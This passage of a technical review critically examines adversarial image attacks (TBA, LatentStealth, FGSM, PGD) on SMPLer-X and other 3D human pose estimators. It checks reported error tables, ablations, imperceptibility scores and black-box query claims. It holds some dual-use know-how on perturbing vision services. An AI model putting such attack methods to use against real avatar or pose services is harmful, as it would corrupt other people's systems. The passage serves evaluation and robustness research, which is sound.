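| UBody, whole-body MPVPE | 41.22 | 58.13 | 16.91 | 41.0% |
| UBody, hand MPVPE | 30.88 | 36.29 | 5.41 | 17.5% |
| UBody, face MPVPE | 16.62 | 21.19 | 4.57 | 27.5% |
| UBody, body PA-MPJPE | 29.29 | 35.36 | 6.07 | 20.7% |
| UBody, hand PA-MPVPE | 8.47 | 9.09 | 0.62 | 7.3% |
| UBody, face PA-MPVPE | 2.24 | 2.43 | 0.19 | 8.5% |
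| 3DPW, body MPJPE | 75.01 | 88.43 | 13.42 | 17.9% |
| 3DPW, body PA-MPJPE | 50.57 | 59.39 | 8.82 | 17.4% |

The 41% growth rate in Li and colleagues' abstract is the highest for this model. The average across all eight measures they report for it on UBody is 19%.

The results for the face are similar to those for the hands. With the necks aligned, the face error rises by 4.57 mm, but Procrustes analysis removes all but 0.19 mm of the increase. TBA therefore mostly turns or tilts the head and leaves the expression nearly unchanged. An average over the whole face could hide a wrong mouth shape, because the lips cover only a small part of the surface. Still, a talk-show avatar under this attack would more likely hold its head at an odd angle than show the wrong expression. In a later table, Li and colleagues list the face MPVPE under TBA as 27.50 mm. This looks like a copying error, since 27.50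 is the percentage increase, and an error of 27.50 mm would be a 65% rise.

These figures probably understate how far the model's output moves, because they measure each estimate's distance from the reference body, and the clean estimate is already some distance from it. If a point is 41 mm from its reference position on the clean photo, and an attack moves it 41 mm at right angles to that error, it ends up 58 mm from the reference. The measured error rises by only 17 mm. This is only an illustration, since real shifts go in all directions. But an audience would see the full movement, especially if the attack came and went.

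Li and colleagues also report anatomically impossible bodies, particularly around the torso, and some photos for which the model produced no plausible body. They show examples of these failures but don't count them, so it is unclear how often an avatar would fail in these ways.

SMPLer-X-H was also the hardest of the four SMPLer-X models to disturb. In a separate test, Li and colleagues computed noise for each model using its own gradients. TBA added 24.25 mm to the UBody MPVPE of the S model, 25.66 mm to B, 22.90 mm to L and 16.91 mm to H. On 3DPW, the added MPJPE fell steadily as model size increased, from 25.48 mm for S to 13.42 mm for H. Larger models seem to resist the attack somewhat better, but the gain is modest given that H has about twenty times as many parameters as S.

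### The ablation

In an ablation, Li and colleagues ran reduced versions of the attack on SMPLer-X-H with the 3DPW images to see how much each component contributes.

| Version | MPJPE (mm) | Growth rate | PA-MPJPE (mm) | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photo | 75.01 | – | 50.57 | – |
| VAE only | 77.88 | 3.8% | 54.19 | 7.2% |
| ControlNet only | 82.90 | 10.5% | 54.62 | 8.0% |
| VAE and ControlNet | 84.86 | 13.1% | 55.36 | 9.5% |
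| PGD only | 79.28 | 5.7% | 54.30 | 7.4% |
| VAE, ControlNet and PGD | 86.46 | 15.3% | 56.34 | 11.4% |
| VAE, ControlNet and adversarial loss | 87.77 | 17.0% | 59.92 | 18.5% |
| Full TBA | 88.43 | 17.9% | 59.39 | 17.4% |

ControlNet contributes the most to the increase in MPJPE. Alone, it adds 7.89 mm, more than half of the full attack's 13.42 mm. Including the VAE as well adds only another 1.96 mm.

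Adding PGD to the other parts changes the error little, raising the MPJPE by 0.66 mm and lowering the PA-MPJPE by 0.53 mm. Each row gives no range over repeated runs, and both networks start from random noise, so differences this small could be due to chance.

The adversarial loss mainly affects posture. Adding it to the two networks raises the MPJPE by only 2.91 mm but nearly doubles the increase in PA-MPJPE, from 4.79 to 9.35 mm. Most of the error that the networks add without this loss disappears when Procrustes analysis rotates and rescales the figure. Adding the loss makes a much larger share of the error come from limbs in the wrong position.

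It is unclear what the two networks were learning in the rows without the adversarial loss. The only other term in the VAE's loss is the pixel penalty, which is lowest when the photo is unchanged. ControlNet would also have its noise-prediction error, which does not depend on poses. Yet the two networks together add 9.85 mm, almost three quarters of the full attack's increase. Unless they had some other training signal, most of the MPJPE increase on 3DPW came from noise that was not aimed at the model.

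The ablation covers one model and a dataset with scores only for the body, so it can't show which component disturbs the hands or face. The closest evidence on that is Li and colleagues' test of the text prompt on UBody, which used five versions of ControlNet's input.

| Prompt | UBody, whole-body MPVPE (mm) | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.98 | 40.7% |
| Distorted grid with chaotic lines | 53.77 | 30.4% |
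| City scene with blurry holograms and glitching lights | 53.02 | 28.6% |
| Fractal noise projected onto a human figure | 52.42 | 27.2% |
| Invisible noise in the fabric over the torso | 58.13 | 41.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the wording has a significant effect and adopt the last prompt. It adds 4 to 6 mm more error than the other three, but only 0.15 mm more than using no prompt. Using no prompt gives a slightly higher whole-body PA-MPVPE, 30.46 mm against 30.00 mm. The chosen prompt does better on the hands, where it raises the PA-MPVPE by 0.62 mm, twice the 0.31 mm increase without a prompt.

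The text prompt seems more likely to hinder the attack than to help it. Stable Diffusion learned to draw from captioned pictures, which probably taught it little about what confuses a pose estimator, so even a prompt that asks for exactly that is unlikely to help much. A prompt for holograms or a grid probably pulls the noise towards a visible design and away from the patterns that the adversarial loss favours.

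### How much would random noise do?

If most of the damage comes from noise in general, random noise should cause some of it too. Li and colleagues tested this on SMPLer-X-H with four strengths of random noise. They write that the results differ from the clean ones by at most 1% and attribute this robustness to the model's large and varied training data, but their own figures don't support the claim.

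| Noise on UBody photos | Whole-body MPVPE (mm) | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.22 | – |
| Random, weakest | 41.26 | 0.1% |
| Random, second level | 41.98 | 1.8% |
| Random, third level | 44.29 | 7.4% |
| Random, strongest | 47.19 | 14.5% |
| TBA | 58.13 | 41.0% |

Only the weakest noise stays within 1% on this measure. The strongest adds 5.97 mm, about a third of what TBA adds. It also raises the body PA-MPJPE by 5.8% and the face MPVPE by 5.4%. The claim holds for finger poses, since the PA-MPVPE of the hands falls from 8.47 to 8.42 mm as the noise gets stronger. Li, Geng and colleagues repeat both the figures and the 1% claim in the LatentStealth paper.

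TBA clearly does more damage than any of the random noise in the test, but it may also change the photo more. Li and colleagues mark the strength of the random noise only with one to four arrows, so readers can't tell whether the strongest level is as strong as TBA's noise. A fairer test would use random noise of the same overall size as TBA's. Another useful test would shuffle the finished noise among the photos. If noise made for one presenter did as much damage to a picture of another, tailoring it to each photo would have achieved nothing.

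### Comparison with FGSM and plain PGD

The single-step FGSM needs no VAE, ControlNet or prompt. Li and colleagues found that it raised SMPLer-X-H's MPVPE on UBody by 55.9%, to 64.27 mm, while TBA raised it by 41.0%. FGSM caused a larger error than TBA on eight of the ten measures they report for this model across the two datasets.

The paper presents TBA as the steadier method because FGSM did better on some measures and worse on others, and sometimes reduced the error. That argument is reasonable for the three smaller models, SMPLer-X-S, B and L. When the attacker used each model's own gradients, TBA raised their UBody MPVPE by 4 to 6 mm more than FGSM did. TBA's noise also carried over better than FGSM's from SMPLer-X-H to the smaller models.

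Li, Geng and colleagues later repeated this kind of comparison and added plain PGD with 20 steps. Their TBA figures match those from the earlier test that used each model's own gradients, but their FGSM figures are quite different. All values in the table are whole-body MPVPE on UBody, in millimetres.

| Model | Clean | TBA | FGSM, TBA paper | FGSM, LatentStealth paper | PGD, LatentStealth paper |
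|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMPLer-X-S | 57.23 | 81.48 | 77.34 | 82.44 | 78.03 |
| SMPLer-X-B | 50.75 | 76.41 | 70.90 | 78.25 | 71.73 |
| SMPLer-X-L | 43.26 | 66.16 | 62.43 | 63.99 | 63.07 |
| SMPLer-X-H | 41.22 | 58.13 | 64.27 | 57.76 | 60.06 |

In the TBA paper, FGSM beats TBA only on H. In the LatentStealth paper, FGSM beats TBA on S and B but loses narrowly on H. The FGSM results for the same model differ by up to 7 mm between the two papers, which is more than the gap between TBA and FGSM in either paper. The teams probably used different noise limits, and if the ranking depends on such settings, these results are weak evidence of which method is better.

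The new PGD results also cast doubt on the ablation. In the TBA paper, PGD alone raised the 3DPW MPJPE of SMPLer-X-H by 5.7%. In the LatentStealth paper, it raised the same measure by 18.3%, to 88.70 mm, slightly more than the full TBA attack at 88.43 mm. The number of steps, the noise limit or the starting point could explain the difference, but the TBA preprint doesn't give the settings needed to check. If the later run is the fairer one, the VAE and ControlNet add nothing to the MPJPE on this model. They may still help in other ways, since TBA beats PGD by 2.22 mm on PA-MPJPE, and by 1.5 to 9.5 mm on 3DPW with the smaller models.

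TBA also needs much more noise for a similar result. Li, Geng and colleagues found that its perturbations on UBody were about 4.5 times as large overall as FGSM's and 3.6 times as large as PGD's.

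## Can the noise be made invisible?

An attack can probably make pose and shape estimates worse with noise too faint to see. Li, Geng and colleagues report that LatentStealth more than doubles SMPLer-X-H's error on UBody while typically changing a colour value by about 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. But noise that faint is hard to reconcile with LatentStealth's use of a VAE, and several of the comparisons with other attacks look faulty.

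### Measuring what a viewer might see

The paper's main measure of visibility is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀( 255 / typical change )

The typical change is the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared change across all colour values. A higher PSNR means fainter noise, and each increase of 20 dB means the typical change is ten times smaller.

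TBA has a PSNR of 13.83 dB, which means a typical change of 52 grey levels. LatentStealth has a PSNR of 47.15 dB, which means a typical change of 1.1. On a plain grey wall with a value of 120, TBA would typically produce values near 68 or 172, and LatentStealth would produce values near 119 or 121.

Some of TBA's low score may come from fading rather than noise. If TBA mixes photo and noise in equal parts, as in one of its two formulas, fading alone would change typical colour values of around 104 by about 52 levels.

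Li, Geng and colleagues add three measures. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of the two images, and identical images score 1. LPIPS passes both images through a trained network and measures how far apart the resulting internal features are, so 0 is best. FID also uses a network's features, but it compares the whole set of altered images with the whole set of clean ones, so a low FID is weak evidence about any single frame.

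| Attack | PSNR (dB) | Typical change (grey levels) | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 46.69 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 2.64 |
| PGD | 40.79 | 2.3 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 7.24 |
| ACA | 29.01 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 11.26 |
| DiffAttack | 40.63 | 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 7.43 |
| TBA | 13.83 | 51.9 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 62.04 |
| LatentStealth | 47.15 | 1.1 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 1.89 |

ACA and DiffAttack, two attacks from other teams, use diffusion models, the type of image generator behind Stable Diffusion. ACA has the best SSIM and LPIPS but the second-worst PSNR and FID. These metrics can disagree because a change such as brightening a whole photo by nine levels would lower its PSNR to 29 dB but leave its structure intact. LatentStealth ranks first on PSNR and FID and second on SSIM and LPIPS, though its PSNR is less than half a decibel higher than plain FGSM's.

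The evidence that the noise is invisible consists of these automatic scores and example pictures. As a rough check, the ratings that Shah and colleagues collected put the chance of a viewer noticing noise of up to 8 levels at 48%. Li, Geng and colleagues list a maximum change of 0.01 for LatentStealth, or about 2.5 levels, which most viewers would presumably miss.

### From the photo to a code and back

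LatentStealth makes its starting noise with a VAE that Stability AI published as part of Stable Diffusion. Anyone can download the VAE, and Li, Geng and colleagues use it without further training.

The encoder turns the photo x into a code z, and LatentStealth adds a little random noise ε to it:

ẑ = z + η · ε

The setting η controls the strength and is normally 0.05. If the numbers in the code followed a standard bell curve, this would raise their variance from 1 to only 1.0025, so the new code would still look ordinary to the decoder G. The decoder turns it into a picture, and the difference from the photo becomes the starting perturbation:

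Δx = G(ẑ) − x

If a colour value was 120 in the photo and comes back as 123, its starting perturbation is +3. LatentStealth adds these perturbations to the original photo and refines them in three steps, but TBA has to train two networks before it starts refining.

### The argument for starting in the code

Li, Geng and colleagues justify this start with a derivation. It uses the Jacobian, a table of slopes that lists how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. For a small change to the code, the change in the picture is roughly the decoder's Jacobian J_G times the change in the code. Multiplying by the Jacobian of the pose model, J_P, gives the change in the estimated pose:

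pose change ≈ J_P · J_G · (η · ε) = J · (η · ε)

The combined table J stretches some directions in the code more than others. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the greatest stretch, and v₁ is the direction in which it occurs. A change of length η along v₁ moves the pose numbers by η · σ₁. If the attacker counts a pose change of δ as a success, the smallest sufficient strength is

η = δ / σ₁

A tiny change to the code could therefore have a large effect, provided that it points along v₁.

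LatentStealth draws ε at random instead of finding v₁, which would require working with both Jacobians. In a code with thousands of numbers, a random draw points almost entirely in other directions. Stable Diffusion's VAE turns each block of 8 by 8 pixels into four numbers, so a photo of 512 by 384 pixels has a code of 12,288 numbers. Suppose changes along v₁ grow tenfold and changes in every other direction keep their length. A change of length 0.05 along v₁ then moves the output by 0.5, while a random change of the same length moves it by about 0.05. LatentStealth's noise is much longer, about 5.5 for a code of this size, and may well have an effect even though it isn't aimed along v₁.

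A test of different values of η fits the derivation poorly. In the paper's formula, the average squared pose change from random noise is η² times a constant, so noise five times as strong should move the pose five times as far before refinement. Yet when η rose from 0.05 to 0.25, SMPLer-X-H's final error on 3DPW fell slightly, from 103.45 to 101.12 mm. The errors of the three smaller models changed just as little. Li, Geng and colleagues suggest that the model is sensitive only to specific directions in the code. That wouldn't explain the flat result, because stronger random noise is also stronger along those directions. It is more likely that the added noise matters little and that something else in the starting pattern or the refinement causes most of the increase in error.

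### Refinement in pixel space

The loss that guides the refinement has two parts:

loss = −( pose error² + build error² + expression error² ) + average squared pixel change

Minimizing LatentStealth's loss pushes the model's estimate away from a reference while keeping the altered photo close to the original. Its formula and algorithm use the true pose, body shape and expression as the reference, but an attacker wouldn't have these during a live stream. TBA's loss is similar but uses the model's output on the clean photo as the reference.

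This choice may also account for part of LatentStealth's lead. In the earlier example, a point was already 41 mm from the reference. An attack moved it another 41 mm at right angles to that error, and the measured error rose only to 58 mm. Moving it the same distance directly away from the reference would raise the error to 82 mm, and an attack with access to the reference can aim in that direction. The paper doesn't specify which loss FGSM and PGD used.

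At each step LatentStealth updates the noise roughly as follows:

new Δx = Δx + step size × ( attack gradient − λ · Δx )

The attack gradient is the direction that raises the pose error, and computing it normally requires the model's weights. The second term shrinks the existing noise, with λ set to 0.5. Unlike PGD, the update uses the gradient's size rather than just its sign, and nothing clips the result to a limit. The step size therefore strongly affects both the damage and the visibility of the noise, but the listed settings don't include it.

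The update also doesn't follow from the loss as printed. The loss averages the pixel change over the whole image, so its gradient at any single pixel is tiny. For a photo of 512 by 384 pixels and a step size of 1, following that gradient would remove about a hundred-thousandth of the noise per step, while the update with λ = 0.5 would remove half. One of the paper's equations also has the wrong sign. It adds the gradient of a loss that the attack is supposed to lower, although the algorithm correctly subtracts it.

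LatentStealth switches from refining the code to refining the pixels at this stage to save memory. Refining the code means working backwards through the decoder as well as the pose model. Li, Geng and colleagues estimate that this takes n × d operations for n pixel values and d code numbers, compared with n for the pixels alone. That overstates the difference, since gradient software never writes out the full Jacobian. Refining the code still took 43.33 GB of graphics memory for SMPLer-X-S and 43.79 GB for the much larger SMPLer-X-L, so the decoder must account for most of it. With SMPLer-X-H, the 45 GB system ran out of memory. LatentStealth itself needed 7.47 to 12.83 GB, which a good gaming card can provide.

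### The error on SMPLer-X-H

LatentStealth adds 47.38 mm to SMPLer-X-H's whole-body error on UBody, almost three times as much as TBA. On 3DPW, it adds about twice as much as TBA.

| Attack | UBody, whole-body MPVPE (mm) | Growth rate | 3DPW, body MPJPE (mm) | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.22 | – | 75.01 | – |
| ACA | 46.29 | 12.3% | 77.30 | 3.1% |
| DiffAttack | 53.41 | 29.6% | 80.46 | 7.3% |
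| FGSM | 57.76 | 40.1% | 84.40 | 12.5% |
| TBA | 58.13 | 41.0% | 88.43 | 17.9% |
| PGD | 60.06 | 45.7% | 88.70 | 18.3% |
| LatentStealth | 88.60 | 114.9% | 103.45 | 37.9% |

It changes the posture more than TBA does. On UBody, the body PA-MPJPE rises by 21.19 mm, from 29.29 to 50.48 mm, compared with 6.07 mm under TBA. An avatar under this attack would have misplaced limbs as well as a tilted trunk. The hands again mostly point the wrong way or are in the wrong place. Their MPVPE rises by 17.81 mm but their PA-MPVPE by only 1.43 mm, so the fingers keep roughly the right shape. The face shows the same pattern, with MPVPE rising by 11.76 mm and PA-MPVPE by 0.56 mm.

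Whole-body error on UBody also rises for the other models, by 72% for SMPLer-X-S and by 111% for both SMPLer-X-B and SMPLer-X-L. It goes from 86.36 to 134.39 mm for OSX and from 93.81 to 128.57 mm for Hand4Whole.

More steps do much more damage:

| Refinement steps | UBody, whole-body MPVPE (mm) | 3DPW, body MPJPE (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.90 | 82.28 |
| 3 | 88.60 | 103.45 |
| 5 | 115.86 | 127.04 |
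| 7 | 144.96 | 153.67 |
| 9 | 161.56 | 177.11 |

At nine steps, the avatar would no longer be recognisable as the presenter, but the noise might also become visible, since nothing limits it. Li, Geng and colleagues chose three steps to reduce computation, and they report image-quality scores for only one version of the attack.

### Does the latent start help?

The ablation compares LatentStealth with three simpler versions. All values are whole-body MPVPE on UBody, in millimetres.

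| Version | S | B | L | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photo | 57.23 | 50.75 | 43.26 | 41.22 |
| Random pixel noise, then refinement | 76.07 | 74.09 | 69.94 | 63.43 |
| Noise in the code, no refinement | 67.46 | 56.79 | 50.45 | 47.68 |
| Noise in the code, refined in the code | 60.28 | 47.74 | 47.74 | out of memory |
| LatentStealth | 98.24 | 106.97 | 91.46 | 88.60 |

On H, the error rises by 54% when starting from random pixel noise, by 16% with latent noise and no refinement, and by 115% with the full method. The full method's increase of 47.38 mm is well above the sum of the other two, 28.67 mm, so the latent start seems to make the later steps more effective. The comparison would be more convincing if both starts contained the same amount of noise, but the paper doesn't give those amounts.

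It also lacks a control that encodes and decodes the photo without adding noise, which would isolate the effect of the latent noise. The 16% could come largely from the VAE's imperfect reconstruction of the photo. That would also explain why η made so little difference.

The results for refining in the code are less reliable. All eight error values for SMPLer-X-B are identical to those for L, to the hundredth of a millimetre. For B they are also lower than the clean errors, which would mean that the attack improved the model. Someone almost certainly copied a row. For S and L, refining in the code leaves a smaller error than no refinement. The published update for the code has the same wrong sign as the pixel equation, so running it as printed would weaken the attack. The pixel penalty could also have pulled the picture back towards the photo. Either way, these figures show that refining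 in the code needs a lot of memory, but not that it is a poor method.

### The VAE problem

No VAE of this kind returns an exact copy of a photo. Stability AI's *Improved Autoencoders*, the page that accompanies the VAE, reports an average PSNR between photos and their rebuilt copies of 24.5 dB on COCO and 27.3 dB on a set of more attractive pictures. Those values correspond to typical changes of 15 and 11 grey levels, without any adversarial noise. LatentStealth's starting perturbation is the difference between the decoded picture and the original photo, so it includes all of this copying error. The derivation leaves the error out by treating the decoded picture as equal to the photo.

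The finished noise would therefore have to be ten to fourteen times smaller than the error of an ordinary copy. Image size might explain some of the gap. Stability AI tested images of 256 by 256 pixels, and a VAE usually copies larger photos better because each compressed block covers less of the scene. But a 20 dB gain from size alone would be surprising. ACA also works in the latent space of a diffusion model, and its 29.01 dB is about what one would expect.

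The refinement could shrink the noise, but three steps would be enough only if each removed more than half of the remaining noise. Even then, the maximum change of 0.01 would be hard to explain. Copying errors are small on a plain wall and much larger along sharp edges, in hair and in printed text, so the largest error should be many times the typical one, but here it is only about twice as large. That looks like noise clipped at a limit, yet the algorithm has no clipping step.

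Another possible explanation is that the team may have measured the final images against the VAE's copies instead of the original photos. The copying error would then not be counted, and 47 dB would be plausible. The attack might still be hard to spot. Stability AI describes this VAE's output as somewhat smoother, and a viewer without the original for comparison has little reason to suspect an attack when a face looks slightly soft. But saying the attack is hard to spot under those conditions is a weaker claim than saying it changes the image by one grey level.

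The paper's measurements of perturbation size are also inconsistent. Its PSNR scores imply that TBA's typical change is 44 times FGSM's and 22 times PGD's, but its figures for overall perturbation size give ratios of only 4.5 and 3.6. If TBA typically changes colour values by 52 levels, the overall size figures imply a change of about 14 levels for PGD. That would fit the maximum of 0.10, or 25 levels, that the paper lists for PGD, since repeated full-size steps tend to push the noise towards its limit. The 2.3 levels implied by the PSNR scores would be strangely low. Unless the two sets of figures come from different images, at least some of the PSNR scores are probably too high.

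### Weak baselines and copied numbers

PGD's result is the best reason to doubt the size of LatentStealth's lead. PGD ran for 20 steps, and its noise reached a maximum of 0.10, ten times LatentStealth's. PGD could therefore have produced any photo that LatentStealth made with changes of at most 0.01. A well-tuned PGD should have found an attack at least as harmful, but it added 18.84 mm of error on UBody, compared with LatentStealth's 47.38 mm.

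The simpler version of LatentStealth, which starts from random pixel noise, is close to PGD in design, but it beat PGD on all the SMPLer-X models except S, with three steps instead of 20. After a single step, LatentStealth's error of 58.90 mm is almost the same as FGSM's 57.76 mm. Its advantage appears only with further steps, which should have helped PGD too. PGD may have had a poor step size or a different loss. A fair test would give PGD the same loss, the same limit and a latent start.

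FGSM and PGD have essentially no effect on Hand4Whole. Its 3DPW error is 100.66 mm on clean photos and under both attacks. Even harmless noise would normally shift an average by a few hundredths of a millimetre, as the weakest random noise did for SMPLer-X-H. Hand4Whole can be attacked, since TBA raises the same error to 115.07 mm. Most likely, either the gradient was zero or the altered photo never reached the model.

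The clean error for Hand4Whole on UBody also changed between the papers, from 103.13 mm in the TBA paper to 93.81 mm in the LatentStealth paper. For OSX, seven of the eight clean values on UBody agree to within 0.01 mm. The eighth, the PA-MPVPE of the face, is 3.33 mm in the TBA paper and 3.54 mm in the LatentStealth paper. The TBA paper lists 3.54 mm as the error under attack, so the number probably ended up in the wrong column.

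That slip affects one of the paper's conclusions. Li, Geng and colleagues cite this measure when they suggest that attacks can sometimes improve a model's accuracy. With 3.33 mm as the clean value, ACA and DiffAttack raise the error instead of lowering it, and the reductions under FGSM and PGD shrink from 7% to about 1%. Only TBA still lowers the error noticeably.

At least one of the mistakes understates LatentStealth's effect. The abstract of the version first posted as UBA gives average increases from 17.27% to 58.21%. The lower figure is too low to be an average, because the text puts the smallest single increase on 3DPW at 17.92%. The averages in the tables run from 21%, for OSX on 3DPW, to 58%, for SMPLer-X-L on UBody.

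The paper does not link to any code. With the code and a few finished images, another team could measure the noise against the original photos, run PGD with the same loss, and check whether the effect persists after compression, which Li, Geng and colleagues say they did not test.

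## Do the attacks work without access to the model?

TBA's noise also increases the error of models whose weights the attacker never used, by 4% to 38% on UBody. LatentStealth needs the target model's gradients, although Li, Geng and colleagues describe an attacker who sees only the model's outputs. The OKS Attack needs only outputs, but it targets 2D pose models and may query the model 902 times for a single video frame.

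| Attack | Access its developers describe | Access the computation needs |
|---|---|---|
| TBA on SMPLer-X-H | white-box | the target's gradients |
| TBA on other models | black-box | SMPLer-X-H's gradients, nothing from the target |
| LatentStealth | a few outputs | the target's gradients |
| OKS Attack | outputs only | outputs only |

### How far TBA's noise carries

Li and colleagues used SMPLer-X-H's gradients to compute noise for the test photos, then ran five other models on the same altered photos. They repeated the test on the three smaller SMPLer-X models with FGSM noise from SMPLer-X-H. The errors below are whole-body MPVPE on UBody, in millimetres.

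| Model | Clean | TBA noise from H | Growth rate | FGSM noise from H | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMPLer-X-H (source) | 41.22 | 58.13 | 41.0% | 64.27 | 55.9% |
| SMPLer-X-L | 43.26 | 58.29 | 34.7% | 56.52 | 30.7% |
| SMPLer-X-B | 50.75 | 70.22 | 38.4% | 58.05 | 14.4% |
| SMPLer-X-S | 57.23 | 78.76 | 37.6% | 59.51 | 4.0% |
| OSX | 86.37 | 89.93 | 4.1% | – | – |
| Hand4Whole | 103.13 | 127.88 | 24.0% | – | – |

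FGSM does more damage than TBA on the source model, but its effect shrinks as the models get smaller and almost disappears on SMPLer-X-S. FGSM even slightly improves the finger estimates of the three smaller models, lowering the PA-MPVPE of the hands by 0.9% to 3.8%. TBA raises the whole-body error of all four SMPLer-X models by more than a third.

Li and colleagues report that TBA increases this measure by 31.17% on average. The six percentages in their table average 29.98%, and one of them is for SMPLer-X-H, the model whose gradients were used to generate the noise. The other five average 27.8%.

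The gap between model families is smaller on 3DPW. TBA's noise raises the body MPJPE by 26.4% on SMPLer-X-S, 13.2% on Hand4Whole and 9.2% on OSX. The effect of FGSM's noise again drops, from a 21.6% increase on the source model to about 2% on SMPLer-X-S.

### Shared features or simply strong noise?

Noise transfers when two models respond to the same pixels in the same way. To a first approximation, small changes δ to the colour values raise a model's loss by

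rise in loss ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where each g is the slope of the loss for one colour value. FGSM gives each δ the sign of the source model's slope. If the target's slopes have the same signs, every term is positive and the loss rises as much as it can. If half the signs differ, the terms roughly cancel. When a share p of the signs agree and the slopes are of similar size, the transferred noise achieves 2p − 1 of what the target's own gradient would.

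FGSM noise from SMPLer-X-H adds 13.26 mm to the error of SMPLer-X-L, which is 69% of the 19.17 mm added by noise from L's own gradients. The share falls to 36% on B and 11% on S. By this rough formula, about 85% of the gradient signs agree between H and L but only 56% between H and S, where chance would give 50%.

The SMPLer-X models share a design and training data, and they all divide the image into the same 768 patches, each 16 pixels square. Li and colleagues attribute TBA's strong results on this family to the shared architecture.

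Architecture alone doesn't explain the results well, though. Cai and colleagues point out that OSX is the least affected model on UBody, even though it also uses a vision transformer, the type of network behind SMPLer-X. They add that OSX's developers trained it on only a few datasets, so shared training data may matter more than shared design. Hand4Whole shares neither training data nor design with SMPLer-X-H, yet TBA adds 24.75 mm to its error, more than to any other model in the test.

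Nearly all of Hand4Whole's extra error is in the body. The body PA-MPJPE rises by 33%, while the face MPVPE rises by 0.02 mm. This may be because TBA's text prompt specifies noise over the torso. Hand4Whole crops the hands and face before analysing them, and those crops may contain little of the noise.

Within the SMPLer-X family, TBA's noise made for H keeps 66% of its effect on L, 76% on B and 89% on S. This is also the wrong order for an attack that relies on shared features, which should transfer best to L, the closest to H in size, as FGSM does. On one measure of posture, the body PA-MPJPE, S's error is slightly higher with noise made for H (46.58 mm) than with noise made for S itself (46.06 mm), so access to S's gradients gained the attacker nothing on that measure.

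The most likely explanation is that much of the damage TBA transfers to other models comes from the strength of its noise, which smaller models tolerate less well. Li and colleagues report random-noise results only for SMPLer-X-H, so their results can't confirm this.

The results for the two unrelated models may not be stable either. When Li, Geng and colleagues ran TBA again on UBody, it raised OSX's error by 10.89 mm (13%) and Hand4Whole's by 10.50 mm (11%). The first paper reported increases of 4% and 24%. The second team may have used each model's own gradients, but then noise tailored to Hand4Whole would have done less than half the damage of noise made for another model, which would be odd. Their clean error for Hand4Whole was also lower, so the test set-up probably changed.

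These figures are a weak guide for an attacker who doesn't know which model a service runs. A service that runs a model closely related to SMPLer-X would probably be the easiest target. *SMPLest-X*, the successor to SMPLer-X, would be a good test of this because it keeps the same crop and patch grid, but neither attack paper includes it.

### Can three queries supply a gradient?

The first version of the LatentStealth paper calls the method a black-box attack, "achieving success through API queries alone". An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send images to a service and receive results. The revised version drops "black-box" from its title but still assumes an attacker who doesn't know the model's architecture or training data and can request only a limited number of outputs.

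Such an attacker can't carry out the published update. Each refinement step moves the noise along the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. By the chain rule, the part of the gradient that raises the pose error is

attack gradient = 2 · J_Pᵀ · ( P(x′) − reference )

P(x′) is the 179 numbers that the model returns for the altered image, and J_P is the table of slopes showing how each number changes with each colour value. One query returns P(x′) but none of J_P. An attacker who has the weights can compute the whole product in one backward pass.

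*SMPLest-X* (2025) describes the input for both SMPLer-X and its successor as a crop resized to 512 by 384 pixels. Such a crop has 589,824 colour values, so the table J_P contains about 106 million slopes, while three queries return only 537 numbers.

An attacker could estimate the gradient from outputs by changing one colour value at a time. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the standard formula, known as a finite difference:

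slope for value i ≈ ( L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x) ) / h

The term h·eᵢ adds a small amount h to value i and leaves the other values unchanged. If raising one red value from 120 to 121 increases the loss from 4.0000 to 4.0002, the slope for that value is 0.0002. The attacker then restores the value and moves on to the next. The whole process takes one query for the starting image and one for each colour value. A service that rounds its outputs might hide such small differences.

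*ZOO* (2017) presented a query attack on image classifiers that evaluates the model twice per input value, and warned that a naive version can be impractical for large models. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, *GenAttack* (2018) puts the number of queries at 536,406 per step. The same calculation for an EHPS crop gives more than a million.

| Method | Queries for one step on a 512 by 384 crop |
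|---|---|
| Test each colour value once | 589,825 |
| Test each colour value twice | 1,179,648 |
| Test each number in the VAE's code once | 12,289 |
| LatentStealth, as described | 1 |

Cai and colleagues measured a speed of 17.5 images per second for SMPLer-X-H. At that speed, even the fastest pixel estimate would take more than nine hours per step. Working in the VAE's code would cut that time about 48-fold, but LatentStealth refines its noise in the pixels.

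Three queries are too few, even with shortcuts. *ZOO* can estimate the slope for one randomly chosen colour value and change only that value, which takes two queries. An attacker limited to three queries could therefore change only one of the 589,824 colour values.

Another approach is to test random patterns that change all the colour values at once. On average, k random directions capture a share k/n of the gradient's squared length, where n is the number of colour values. With three directions, a step along the estimated gradient would raise the loss by about 0.2% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. Reaching half the true gradient's effect would take about 147,000 directions. *Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (2019) says that both the value-by-value and the random approach need many queries, since every test uses one.

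An attacker without gradients could try three noise patterns from the VAE and keep the most harmful one. This would probably add little error, because the VAE's noise without refinement does only a fraction of the full attack's damage, and the best of three patterns is unlikely to do as much.

The paper's memory figures also suggest that the target model ran on the attacker's own graphics card. The version of the attack that refines random pixel noise used more memory for larger models: 2.73 GB for SMPLer-X-S, 3.45 GB for B, 6.20 GB for L and 9.93 GB for H. If a remote service had run the model, the attacker's memory use would hardly have depended on the model's size. The version without refinement used 6.24 to 7.04 GB, with no clear relation to model size. The figures are only supporting evidence, since the team could have run a local copy in place of a remote service and read only its outputs.

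The confusion may come from the word "query". In the TBA paper, Li and colleagues describe refining their noise by "querying" the model and using its gradients. If the LatentStealth team, which shares several members, uses the word the same way, "three queries" means three gradient steps.

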